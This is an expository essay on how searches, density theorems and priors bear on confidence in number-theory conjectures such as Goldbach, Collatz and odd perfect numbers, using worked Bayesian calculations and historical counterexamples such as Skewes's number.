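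The same figures can be applied to the project as a whole. If each of 17 candidates has an independent 1% chance of being an exception, the credence that none of them is an exception is 0.99^17, or about 0.84. Suppose the search to 40 million clears twelve candidates by finding enormous primes and leaves five, each with a 3% chance of being an exception. The credence in the conjecture is then 0.97^5, or about 0.86, which is about two percentage points higher than before the search.

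If the same search had cleared only five candidates and left twelve, the credence would have dropped to about 0.70, even though fewer possible counterexamples would have remained than at the start.

The model predicts about eleven primes from 17 candidates, close to the twelve that searchers found. This is only a loose check, because the candidates have different values of c and the searches didn't all start at the same exponent.

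The person who had run the project's computers for eight years asked on LessWrong how confident to be in the conjecture, and whether a prior of 50% or 90% would be reasonable. If the doubt is spread evenly over the 17 candidates, the search described above raises a prior of 50% to about 55% and a prior of 90% to about 91%. The search therefore does little to correct a poor prior.

Covering sets are better evidence than a general impression of the conjecture. A covering set is a set of primes that includes a factor of every number in a candidate's sequence. The known Sierpiński numbers tend to have small covering sets. For 271129, for example, the primes 3, 5, 7, 13, 17 and 241 are enough. None of the five remaining candidates has a small covering set, which can be shown for each by finding one number in its sequence with no small prime factor.

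Algebra provides another way to avoid primes. For any whole number x,

**4x⁴ + 1 = (2x² + 2x + 1)(2x² − 2x + 1)**

If k is a fourth power, this identity splits k × 2^n + 1 into two factors whenever n is 2 more than a multiple of 4, so a set of primes only has to cover the other exponents. None of the five is a fourth power. An exception would therefore need a covering set that includes large primes, or some reason nobody has thought of. This makes 1% look more sensible than 10%, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1% and 0.1%.

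The five candidates could go decades without giving a prime, and that would be no cause for alarm. With c at 0.3, the exponent has to grow tenfold for a candidate to have an even chance of giving a prime. For a nine in ten chance, it has to grow about 2,000-fold, and the numbers to be tested would have tens of billions of digits.

### Counting future support now

The organiser also wondered whether they should become more confident in the conjecture now if they expected the next batch of tests to make them more confident.

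The rules of probability give a definite answer. Let H be a hypothesis, and let a test have two possible outcomes, E and not E. Then

**P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E) = P(H)**

because the two products on the left are the probabilities of "H and E" and "H and not E", which together make up H. The left side is the credence a person expects to have after the test, averaged over what might happen, and the right side is their credence now. Philosophers call this the conservation of expected evidence. For the candidate with a 1% suspicion, the numbers work out as follows.

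| Result of the search to 40 million | Chance of this result | Credence that the candidate is no exception |
|---|---|---|
| A prime | 0.66 | 1 |
| No prime | 0.34 | 0.97 |

The average is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.97, or 0.99, the same as the starting credence. The search will probably raise the credence by only 0.01, but it could instead lower it by about 0.02.

So the organiser was partly right. If someone expects their credence to be higher on average in the future, their present credence is too low and they should raise it now. Their reasons for expecting primes, such as the c/n estimate and the lack of small covering sets, justify the increase. Once they have taken those reasons into account, they can't expect the tests to raise their credence further on average. Someone who raises their credence because a prime is likely to turn up, and raises it by the full amount again when one does, has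 counted the same evidence twice.

The rule assumes that people have already worked out what each result would mean. Someone who hasn't can become more confident just by doing the calculation, like Corfield's student who noticed that the cone formula also gave the area of a ring.

### Exceptions that must be rare

Nobody can list the remaining candidates for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but mathematicians have proved that counterexamples would be rare. By 1938 Nikolai Chudakov, Johannes van der Corput and Theodor Estermann had each shown that they have density zero, meaning that the share of even numbers up to x that aren't the sum of two primes approaches zero as x grows. Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan proved in 1975 that the number of counterexamples up to x grows no faster than x raised to some fixed power below 1, and János Pintz later lowered the exponent to 0.72.

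A recent proof has lowered the exponent further. In the 1920s G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that it could be made arbitrarily close to 1/2 if the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, was true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the proof Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 covers these functions too, so Hardy and Littlewood's bound no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Ignoring constants, the bound reduces the number of possible exceptions up to 10^40 from about 10^29 to about 10^20.

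However, a set can have density zero and still be infinite. The primes, for example, make up 16.8% of the numbers up to a thousand, 7.8% up to a million and 5.1% up to a billion, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The "conjecture" that every whole number above 1 is a product of two smaller ones is therefore true for almost all numbers but false for the infinitely many primes. Gowers's invented rival to Goldbach's conjecture, in which only the powers of one gigantic number fail, is also consistent with all these density theorems.

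By Pólya's rule, the density theorem now adds little to confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. After so long a search without an exception, hardly anybody would expect exceptions to make up a fixed share of all even numbers. If someone today had never heard of the theorem and gave it a probability of 0.99, learning that it had been proved would raise a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture to only about 0.91. The theorem was hard to prove, but that doesn't mean it was likely to be false.

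### Almost all Collatz orbits

The Collatz conjecture shows how easily "almost all" can mislead. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve the number when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 5 gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, after which the sequence repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. The conjecture was still open on 1 December 2026, when theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on the mathematics site Mathstodon, suggested it as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain.

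A counterexample to the Collatz conjecture would be a starting number whose sequence either grows without bound or enters a loop other than 4, 2, 1. Sinclair-Banks reports in *Mathematics may not yet be ready for such problems* that computers had checked every starting number up to 2^71 by May 2025, and that any other loop must have at least 355,504,839,929 steps.

In 1976 Rino Terras proved that almost all starting numbers eventually lead to a smaller number. His argument, as Sinclair-Banks presents it, uses a version of the rule that combines each odd step with the halving that always follows it. An odd step then multiplies a large number by about 3/2, and an even step multiplies it by 1/2. The pattern of odd and even over the first k steps depends only on the remainder when the starting number is divided by 2^k. Each of the 2^k patterns belongs to exactly one remainder, so they are all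 equally common, like the results of k fair coin tosses. A pattern takes large numbers below their starting value if, for some l, its first l steps include d odd ones and 3^d is smaller than 2^l. Only patterns with more than about 63% odd steps avoid this, and they become rare as k grows.

| Steps | Patterns that haven't brought the number down | Share of all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 6.25% |
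| 20 | 27,328 | 2.6% |
| 30 | 12,771,274 | 1.2% |

The set's share falls while the number of patterns in it rises. The set never becomes empty, because the number 2^k − 1 always starts with k odd steps. For example, 31 = 2^5 − 1 starts with 31, 47, 71, 107 and 161.

If every starting number above 1 dropped below its starting value, the conjecture would follow, because each number would fall to a smaller one, then a smaller one again, and so on down to 1. The argument fails when "every" is weakened to "almost every", because a number may fall to one of the exceptions.

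Terence Tao proved a much stronger result in 2019. Choose any function f(n) that grows to infinity, however slowly, such as log(log(log n)). Then almost every starting number n reaches a value below f(n). ("Almost every" here uses a measure that gives each number n a weight of 1/n.)

Neither theorem implies that counterexamples are extremely rare. Terras and Tao showed that numbers that fail to come down are rare, but a number can come down a long way without reaching 1. Suppose that half of all starting numbers fell into a second loop whose smallest member was a huge number m. Those numbers would never reach 1, but all those above m would still drop below where they started. Since f(n) eventually grows past m, all but finitely many of them would also reach a value below f(n).

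A result from September 2026 limits the counterexamples themselves. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents and mathematicians work on proofs, lists a theorem by Lech Mazur that at least some fixed positive share of starting numbers reach 1. The theorem was checked in the proof-checking language Lean, and it leaves open whether the rest reach 1.

The Collatz conjecture also can't have just one counterexample. If n fails to reach 1, so do 2n, 4n, 8n and every other number that leads to n. Ilia Krasikov and Jeffrey Lagarias proved that one counterexample would produce at least x^0.84 of them up to x, once x is large enough. That minimum is still a vanishing share of all numbers, but it means that proving counterexamples are sparse enough would rule them out entirely, which isn't the case for Goldbach's conjecture. For example, a proof that fewer than x^0.8 starting numbers up to x fail to reach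 1 would prove the Collatz conjecture. An upper bound that stays above x^0.84 would leave the question open, however small a share of numbers it allows.

### Exceptions with many conditions to meet

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. All known perfect numbers are even, and a very old conjecture is that no odd one exists. Much of the work on it has been to prove what properties an odd perfect number would need to have.

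Euler found the first strong condition. If N is perfect, all its divisors, including N, add up to 2N. This sum is a product with one factor for each prime p that divides N. If p appears a times in N, the factor is 1 + p + p² + … + p^a. When N is odd, 2N is twice an odd number, so exactly one factor is even. Each factor is a sum of a + 1 odd numbers, so it is even exactly when a is odd. So exactly one prime appears an odd number of times, and N is a power of that prime multiplied by a square.

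Later conditions are stricter. In 2012 Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao proved that an odd perfect number must be larger than 10^1500 and have at least 101 prime factors, counting repeats. Pace Nielsen proved in 2015 that it must have at least ten different prime factors, and Takeshi Goto and Yasuo Ohno had already shown that one of them must be larger than 10^8. James Joseph Sylvester had already written in 1888 that it would be "little short of a miracle" for an odd perfect number to escape the conditions on it.

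This impression comes from imagining a number picked at random, which would be very unlikely to meet all the conditions. But mathematicians derived the conditions by assuming that N is odd and perfect, so any odd perfect number would meet them all automatically. Multiplying the small chances together gives an estimate of how rare such numbers are, but doesn't show whether any exist. For example, a number picked at random is very unlikely to be both even and prime, but 2 is both.

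How strongly each condition supports the conjecture depends on how likely it was, before the proof, that an odd perfect number would break the condition if one existed. Euler's condition is weak evidence because his argument uses only the fact that the divisors add up to twice an odd number, which is also true of many numbers that aren't perfect. The divisors of 45, for example, add up to 78, which is twice 39, and 45 is 5 × 3², the form Euler's argument requires. Like Kempe's step for countries with three neighbours, the argument would have worked whether or not the conjecture was true. The size bound is the same kind of evidence as a search up to 10^1500 that found no odd perfect numbers.

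René Descartes found a number that shows how close one can come. He noticed that

**198,585,576,189 = 3² × 7² × 11² × 13² × 22,021**

would be an odd perfect number if 22,021 were prime. Put 22,022 into the product as the factor for 22,021, and the total is exactly twice the number. Unfortunately 22,021 is 19² × 61. Any argument against odd perfect numbers that never used the fact that their prime factors are really prime would also rule out Descartes's number, which exists.

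### Conditions that described something real

Group theorists have worked out the properties of some strange objects before knowing that the objects existed. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. Most finite simple groups belong to infinite families. By 1873 Émile Mathieu had found five that don't, and nobody found another for almost a century. Someone who conjectured in 1964 that there were no more could have cited a long unsuccessful search as evidence.

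The following year Zvonimir Janko deduced that a simple group would have 175,560 elements if one of its parts had a certain structure, and he then constructed the group from 7 × 7 tables of numbers. Others followed, and in 1973 Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess independently predicted the largest one, now known as the Monster, which has about 8 × 10^53 elements. Fischer, Donald Livingstone and Michael Thorne worked out its character table, a 194 × 194 grid of numbers that summarises how the group can act, but Griess constructed the group itself only in 1980. There are 26 of these exceptions, which mathematicians call sporadic groups.

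Not every hypothetical group that looked consistent turned out to exist. In 1974 Ronald Solomon found one that passed all the tests involving the prime 2, and he had to use other primes to rule it out. Ran Levi and Bob Oliver showed in 2002 that its consistent part still describes a real mathematical object of another kind.

So a growing list of conditions can mean that a contradiction is close, or that people are getting to know something real. The updating formula for searches can be turned round to weigh the two. Let p be the credence that the strange object exists, and let d be the chance that, if it doesn't, mathematicians would have found a contradiction by now. If they haven't found one, then

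**new credence that it exists = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))**

For the Monster, d was high because a hypothetical group has to satisfy many exact numerical tests. For instance, any number of dimensions in which the group can act in a basic way must divide the number of its elements. The Monster's smallest such number above 1 is 196,883, which is 47 × 59 × 71, and all three primes divide the size of the group. A group that didn't exist would probably have failed a test like this. If p was 0.2 and d was 0.95, the absence of a contradiction should have raised the credence to about 0.83.

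### The Siegel zero

The generalised Riemann hypothesis implies that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero between 1/2 and 1 on the ordinary number line. A Siegel zero, also called a Landau–Siegel zero, would be a zero in that range extremely close to 1. For about 90 years nobody could rule it out, but mathematicians learned a lot about what it would do. It would push the zeros of other L-functions away from 1, so Siegel zeros would have to be rare. In 1983 Roger Heath-Brown proved that if there were infinitely many Siegel zeros, the twin prime conjecture would be true.

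A LessWrong commenter said that the Siegel zero seemed to behave like a real object with consistent properties, and called this a neglected piece of evidence against the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Another replied that everything looks consistent until somebody shows it isn't real.

Both were partly right. Consistency counts in favour of existence, but only to the extent that a contradiction would have turned up if the object did not exist. Most of what people knew about Siegel zeros consisted of inequalities, which are easier to satisfy than the exact whole-number conditions of group theory, and experts were used to their methods stopping just short of a contradiction. By the formula, if d was 0.3, a credence of 0.02 that Siegel zeros existed should have risen to only about 0.03.

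Siegel zeros don't exist. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that the proof found hidden connections between old concepts and introduced no new ones. Six days later, Thorner used the AI system AxiomProver to extend the approach in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026). The theorem leaves a gap of at least 1/6000 between 1 and the nearest zero for a wide class of functions that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. Siegel zeros would have to come arbitrarily close to 1, so this gap rules them out.

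Alpöge's November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis goes further and excludes every zero between 1/2 and 1. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, but mathematicians had already known for a month that there were none.

### One possible exception

A related problem came down to a single possible counterexample. Whole numbers break up into primes in only one way, but this can fail once √−d is allowed into arithmetic. With √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks up any further. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew nine values of d for which factorisation is still unique, namely 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163, and he believed there were no others. (The last is the 163 in e^(π√163).)

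*An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) describes how Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved in 1934 that there could be at most one more value beyond the nine known. Their proof gave no limit on how large it might be, so no search could have ruled it out. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that it doesn't exist. Using other methods, Dorian Goldfeld showed in 1976 that a tenth value could be no larger than about e^7000, and Joseph Oesterlé later reduced this bound to e^55, which is still about 8 × 10^23.

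Someone in 1934 might have suspected that the one remaining case was a real exception, because the method had ruled out all the others. This reasoning is sound if the method would be expected to rule out the last case too, were it not an exception. Suppose a method rules out 90% of the cases that are not exceptions and never rules out a real exception. If it fails on a case that had a 1% chance of being an exception, that chance rises to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%.

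But Heilbronn and Linfoot's method could only use one exception to rule out another. A large tenth value would produce something like a Siegel zero, which would rule out an eleventh. The method could not rule out a single tenth value, whether or not one existed, so its failure to do so was no reason to believe that one did.

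## How much do checked cases add?

In the updating formula, s is the probability that the search so far would have found a counterexample if the conjecture were false. When people check numbers in increasing order, s depends on how large the smallest counterexample is likely to be. We can't learn that from the search, so to give s a value we need a prior, which is a set of credences about how large the smallest counterexample to a false conjecture of this kind would be.

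Goldbach's conjecture shows how much depends on that prior. Volunteers in the record-holding project had checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 in April 2012, using the equivalent of about 782 years on one processor core, according to the project's web page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*. *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (Llorente-Saguer, September 2026) still gave this as the peer-reviewed record. The search covers every even number with up to 18 digits and about a third of those with 19.

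### Guessing where a false conjecture would fail

Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in Goldbach's conjecture and thinks that, if it is false, its chance of surviving a check of all numbers with up to d digits is 10/(10 + d). Under this slow prior, half of all false conjectures like this one would fail within 10 digits, but a quarter would last beyond 30. Someone else has a fast prior, under which the chance of surviving is 2^(−d/3), so half of the false conjectures fail within three digits and half of the remainder fail within each further three. A third person thinks that the smallest counterexample is equally likely to have any number of digits up to 1,000.

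The chance of surviving is 1 − s, so the new credence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × the chance of surviving).

| Prior | Chance that a false conjecture survives 18 digits | Credence after 18 digits | Credence after 19 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 10/(10 + d) | 0.357 | 0.737 | 0.744 |
| Fast, 2^(−d/3) | 0.016 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Even up to 1,000 digits | 0.982 | 0.5045 | 0.5048 |

All three people started at 0.5 and know about the same search, but one is now almost certain and another is still close to 0.5.

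Under the slow prior, extending the check by one digit adds less than one percentage point to the credence, even though there are nine times as many 19-digit numbers as smaller ones. Raising the credence to 0.9 would require checking all numbers up to 80 digits long. Even checking up to 36 digits, which would raise it to only 0.82, is infeasible with this method. The project took about 48 minutes on one core to test 10^12 numbers near 10^18. At that speed, checking up to 36 digits would take one core about 10^20 years.

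A person who can't choose between the slow and fast priors might give them equal weight. The chance that a false conjecture survives checking to 18 digits is then the average of 0.357 and 0.016, or about 0.19, and the credence in the conjecture is 0.84. Almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the slow prior, because under the fast one a false conjecture would probably have failed already. So further checking adds about as little as it would for someone who used only the slow prior.

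Checking cases adds much more confidence when a proof already covers all sufficiently large numbers. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, gives the weak form of Goldbach's conjecture as an example. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved it for all sufficiently large odd numbers. One of the first explicit limits for "sufficiently large" was 3^(3^15), a number with almost seven million digits, and mathematicians spent decades lowering it. Suppose someone proved the strong form for every even number with more than 30 digits. Under the slow prior, the chance that a false conjecture would first fail at a number with 19 to 30 digits is 10/28 − 10/40, or about 0.11. Credence in the strong form would rise from 0.74 to 0.90, and a finite search could in principle check all the remaining cases.

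These figures assume that the computations contain no errors. The Goldbach project double-checked its results only up to 4 × 10^17, a tenth of the way. Llorente-Saguer had to correct two defects in a graphics-processor program and repeat the verification up to 10^13. If there is a 1% chance that a search would overlook a counterexample within its range, s must be multiplied by 0.99. This lowers the credence under the fast prior from 0.985 to 0.975. It makes little difference under the slow prior, where the main worry is a counterexample among untested numbers.

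### The rule of succession

One famous way to reason from past successes avoids asking where a counterexample would be. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a process in which every trial has the same unknown chance of success, θ. Before the first trial, he treated all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given θ, the chance of n successes in a row is θ^n, and averaging this over all values of θ gives 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m successes in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

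**P(the next m trials succeed, given n successes in n trials) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)**

With m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession.

About 2 × 10^18 even numbers have passed the Goldbach test. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one fails is about 1 in 2 × 10^18. The chance that the next 2 × 10^18 all pass is about one half, and the chance that everything passes up to ten times the present limit is about one tenth. As the number of further cases grows without limit, the probability that they all pass falls to 0. However many cases have passed, a person who follows the rule is therefore practically certain both that the next case will pass and that the conjecture is false.

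This happens because Laplace spread his prior evenly over a continuous range of θ, which gives each single value a probability of 0. The conjecture is true only if θ is exactly 1, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at 0.

The repair is to set aside some credence, w, for the possibility that the conjecture is always true, and to spread only the remaining 1 − w over the values of θ. After n successes,

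**credence in "always true" = w / (w + (1 − w)/(n + 1))**

A billion successes raise even a w of one in a million to 0.999. If w starts at 0.5, the Goldbach search leaves a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10^18 that the conjecture is false.

That is far too confident. The repaired formula is the updating formula with 1/(n + 1) as the chance that a false conjecture survives n cases. Each extra digit of checking then exposes nine tenths of the remaining false conjectures, compared with only about a fifth under the fast prior. Laplace's calculation treats the cases as interchangeable, like draws from one urn. A search would find an exception quickly if exceptions made up a fixed share of all numbers, but the exceptions to a false conjecture may all be enormous, and the calculation doesn't allow for that.

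### Why the early cases count most

Paseau derives a more general result without assuming that the cases are alike. The credence in the whole conjecture equals the credence that the first case holds, times the credence that the second holds given the first, times the credence that the third holds given the first two, and so on. If these factors never rose above, say, 0.999, their infinite product would be 0. For anyone whose credence in the conjecture is above 0, the factors must approach 1.

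In one of Paseau's examples, the probabilities of successive cases, each given that the earlier ones hold, are (1/2)^(1/3), (1/2)^(1/9), (1/2)^(1/27) and so on. The exponents add up to 1/2, so the credence in the conjecture, which is the product of these probabilities, starts at (1/2)^(1/2), or about 0.71. Confirming the first case raises it to 0.89, and confirming the second raises it to 0.96, so all the later cases together can add only about 0.04.

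Anyone who thinks a conjecture might be true cannot coherently also think that larger numbers are always a better test of it than smaller ones. The probability that the conjecture is true is the product of the probabilities that it holds for each number, given that it held for all smaller ones. If those probabilities kept falling as the numbers grew, their product would be 0.

A milder sceptic might think only that the checked numbers are a poor test. Suppose that checking the first block of numbers raises this sceptic's credence in the conjecture from 0.7 to only 0.701. Their credence that the block would pass must then have been 0.7/0.701, or about 0.9986. Paseau calculates that at most 248 other blocks of the same size can have a lower chance of passing, given that all the blocks before them passed. With any more, the product of the chances would drop below 0.7. So even this sceptic has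 to treat the first block as at least as hard a test as all but 248 of the infinitely many others.

But 248 blocks might still be too many to check. Nearly all the support that checking can provide must come from some initial stretch of numbers, though that stretch may be too long for a computer to check.

### Are the checked numbers representative?

Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checked cases should add nothing to confidence in a conjecture about all numbers. He restates the argument in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), then rejects it. He had called a number "minute" if people can write it in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents on top of exponents, so even a number as large as 10^8000 is minute. People can check only minute numbers, and infinitely many numbers are not minute. Since a number's size affects its properties, Baker concluded that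 every possible sample is biased and gives no support to the general claim.

The idea that size matters is much older. In 1884 the logician Gottlob Frege wrote that ordinary generalisation works because one place or moment is as good as another, whereas position in the number series is "not a matter of indifference". He drew on Gottfried Leibniz, who had pointed out how much neighbouring numbers differ. Only even numbers split into two equal parts, three and six are triangular, four and nine are squares, and eight is a cube. Ranges of numbers differ too. As Baker notes, no number from 200 to 300 has more than eight prime factors, counting repeats, but 10^10 has twenty.

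A random sample would avoid this problem. Paseau compares the Goldbach search with a test of the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 at 4 × 10^18 randomly chosen angles, and finds the angle test more convincing because the angles come from the whole range. Nobody can draw a whole number at random in the same way, with every number equally likely, because the chances must add up to 1. Equal positive chances would add up to infinity, and chances of 0 would add up to 0.

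Gowers replies that checking only small numbers is a problem only when there is a reason to suspect that they are misleading, which varies from one conjecture to another. If he learned that the largest possible value of some simple quantity, for a network of n points, was n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might find those ten cases very convincing, because whatever could make the true formula more complicated would almost certainly have shown up by then. In number theory he would want to check much further. He also distinguishes a pattern that lasts a long time and then stops, like the nines in e^(π√163), from one that starts only after a long time. For π not to be normal, a pattern would have to start late in its digits, and he finds it very hard to imagine what could cause that.

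Franklin also argues against Baker that a bias towards small numbers doesn't affect modest conclusions, such as that the next number anyone tests will pass. He adds that people often learn something from biased samples. Before black swans were found in Australia, seeing only white swans in Europe was a reason to expect white ones elsewhere, although a weaker reason than a worldwide sample would have been. Franklin accepts that purely numerical evidence is less reliable in mathematics than in other fields, because a reason for a conjecture to fail may take effect only at huge numbers. He also notes that the reason a conjecture is false can explain why the evidence for it looked so good.

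Baker's 2007 position amounts to setting s to 0 in the updating formula, but plenty of false conjectures do fail at minute numbers. Someone who takes the bias seriously has a reason to choose the slow prior, or an even slower one, but not to ignore the search.

Baker now thinks the bias strengthens the evidence. He suggests that a thousand professional athletes would test a claim about the limits of human strength better than a thousand people picked at random, because the athletes are more likely to exceed the claimed limits. He thinks the numbers up to 1,000 are a similarly tough test for claims about numbers. They include 168 primes and 31 squares, while much further up there are runs of a thousand numbers with no primes or squares. They also include the smallest example of almost every important property, and general claims often fail at such extremes. Goldbach's conjecture, for example,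 has to exclude 2, the only even prime.

He admits that checked cases sometimes add little. Only three numbers up to 1,000 are perfect (6, 28 and 496), so they barely test the conjecture that all perfect numbers are even. Some properties also become more common as numbers grow. The first number that is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways is 87,539,319, so a search up to 1,000 would find none. Sublime numbers, for which both the number of divisors and the sum of the divisors are perfect, are a more extreme case. The smallest is 12, which has six divisors adding up to 28. Someone who checked upwards from 12 might conjecture that there are no others, but there is one with 76 digits.

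Baker's new argument is persuasive for conjectures that would fail because some number had an unusual property. It is less helpful for conjectures about a total that builds up over many numbers, because these can fail without any single number being unusual.

### Counting the ways to succeed

In 2007, Baker thought that mathematicians had good reasons to believe Goldbach's conjecture, because they know both that every tested number passed and by how much. In *Re*, a post to a philosophy mailing list, Jlsperanza (2015) describes how confidence in the conjecture rose sharply around the time that Georg Cantor published a table in 1894 of the number of ways to write each even number up to 1,000 as a sum of two primes. The counts go up and down but tend to rise, as they do for powers of 10.

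| Even number | Ways to write it as a sum of two primes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 127 |
| 100,000 | 810 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,402 |

A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would have a count of 0. If the counts keep rising, the smallest even numbers are the most likely to fail, and they have all passed. This is a reason to prefer the fast prior for this conjecture. Legendre's conjecture, unproved when Paseau wrote, is that there is always a prime between consecutive squares. It is similar, with five primes between 10² and 11² and 23 between 100² and 101².

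The Goldbach project recorded another kind of margin, the smallest prime that can be one of the two primes adding up to each even number. For even numbers up to 4 × 10^18, the largest such prime was 9,781, for 3,325,581,707,333,960,528. Llorente-Saguer gives 3,917 as the maximum up to 10^13, so the largest prime required grew only about two and a half times while the range grew 400,000-fold.

The trend is itself a pattern in small numbers, so a strict sceptic could ask why it should continue. Paseau answers that relying on it is circular only for someone who rejects all reasoning from cases. The counts also closely match what mathematicians would expect if the primes were scattered at random, which gives a reason for the trend.

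### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya checked every n from 2 to 1,500 and found that at least half of the numbers up to n had an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). He suggested in print that this might hold for every larger n too.

Baker reports a rough argument for the conjecture. Primes have an odd number of prime factors (one), and other numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number, so numbers with an odd count should remain more common. But in 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that the conjecture fails somewhere below e^832, a number with 362 digits. Two years later R. Sherman Lehman found a counterexample, 906,180,359, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257.

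A search through three digits raises a starting credence of 0.5 to 0.57 under the slow prior and 0.67 under the fast one. The repaired version of Laplace's rule gives 0.999 after 1,500 cases. Baker thinks Pólya was justified in looking for a proof, and a credence of 0.57 or 0.67 would have been enough for that.

Pólya's conjecture came close to failing within the range he checked. It allows the numbers with an odd count of prime factors and those with an even count to tie, and they tie at 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, 40, 96 and 586. At each of these points, one more number with an even count would have refuted the conjecture. The Goldbach counts, by contrast, moved steadily away from 0.

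A second warning came from theory in 1942, when Albert Ingham showed that Pólya's conjecture implies both the Riemann hypothesis and exact equations between the heights of the zeta function's zeros, in which some of the heights, multiplied by whole numbers, add up to 0. Most people believed the Riemann hypothesis but doubted the equations, and nobody knew of any reason for them to hold. A person who gave the equations a credence of 0.05 couldn't coherently give Pólya's conjecture more than 0.05.

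### Mertens's conjecture

Franz Mertens made a related conjecture in 1897. It leaves out numbers such as 12 and 18, which are divisible by a square larger than 1. Some of the remaining numbers up to n have an even number of prime factors, and the rest have an odd number. Mertens conjectured that the sizes of these two groups differ by less than √n for every n above 1. He had checked this up to 10,000.

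Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted the Mertens conjecture in 1985 without finding a counterexample. They used precise values of the first 2,000 zeros of the zeta function to show that the Mertens function must exceed √n in absolute value for some n. Later computations found no failure up to n = 10^16, even though the conjecture is false.

The margin looked much safer here than in Pólya's case, since the difference never exceeds about 0.57 times √n between n = 200 and 10^14. But a stricter conjecture had already failed. Robert von Sterneck, who extended Mertens's tables to several million, proposed that the difference always stays below half of √n beyond n = 200, and it first exceeds that limit at 7,725,038,629. This showed that a limit could hold for millions of cases and fail later, though it didn't refute Mertens's conjecture. Ingham's result was a stronger warning, because Mertens's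 conjecture also implies doubtful equations between the heights of the zeros.

### Skewes's number

The latest known failure of this kind concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x. The logarithmic integral li(x), the integral of 1/ln t up to x, is a good estimate of π(x). There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and li(x) overestimates that count by about 130. The estimate was too high in every table made by the early twentieth century, and many people thought it always would be.

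In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often, but his proof didn't show where it first becomes too low. In 1933 his student Stanley Skewes proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this happens before about 10^(10^(10^34)), now known as Skewes's number. Baker cites a 2010 result by Yannick Saouter and Patrick Demichel that lowered the limit to a little over 10^316. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* by plusbeauxjours cites Jan Büthe's work showing that the estimate is never too low up to 10^19, so the first failure lies between these two limits.

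After a search through 19 digits, this false claim would have had a credence of 0.74 under the slow prior and 0.99 under the fast one. If it first fails near 10^316, it holds through 315 digits. About 3% of false conjectures last that long under the slow prior, but only about 1 in 10^32 do under the fast one. This one example is enough to show that nobody should use the fast prior for every conjecture. It can't show how common such failures are, because people remember it for being so extreme.

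Skewes's work also supplied the only example in Baker's 2007 paper of a claim that might hold for all minute numbers and then fail. The example relied on the case where the Riemann hypothesis is false, for which the best limit Baker cited was too large to be minute. The 2010 limit is minute, so Baker dropped the example. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 has since ruled out that case.

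The growing margin made this claim look safe. The estimate is about 130 too high at a million and about 22 million too high at 10^18, though as a share of the number of primes, the error falls from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in a billion. A rising margin is reassuring only if it grows faster than the fluctuations that could wipe it out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann published a formula that makes this comparison possible. It contains a term of about half of li(√x), which tends to keep the number of primes below the estimate, and a wave for each zero of the zeta function. Each wave is small, but there are infinitely many of them, and their heights grow at almost the same rate as that term. Littlewood proved that enough of them eventually line up to push the number of primes above the estimate.

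The three failed conjectures all concern running totals in which many small effects can occasionally combine. A Goldbach counterexample would instead be a single even number for which all of a huge number of possible sums fail. Goldbach's conjecture also has no known consequence that specialists think is false, and the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes grows almost in proportion to that number. These are reasons to expect that the conjecture would have failed early if it were false. Someone who had given the slow and fast priors equal weight might therefore favour the fast prior nine to one, which would raise their credence in Goldbach's conjecture after the same search from 0.84 to 0.95.

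## What do random models say about where a conjecture fails?

The slow and fast priors were guesses about how large the smallest counterexample to a false conjecture would be. A random model replaces the guess with a calculation. It treats a fixed mathematical object, such as the primes, as if it were chosen at random, which gives every possible counterexample a probability. Adding those probabilities over the unchecked cases gives the expected number of counterexamples among them. If the total is small, a counterexample is unlikely, because the chance of at least one can't be larger than the expected number. If the total is infinite and the cases are independent, then under the model there are infinitely many counterexamples with probability 1.

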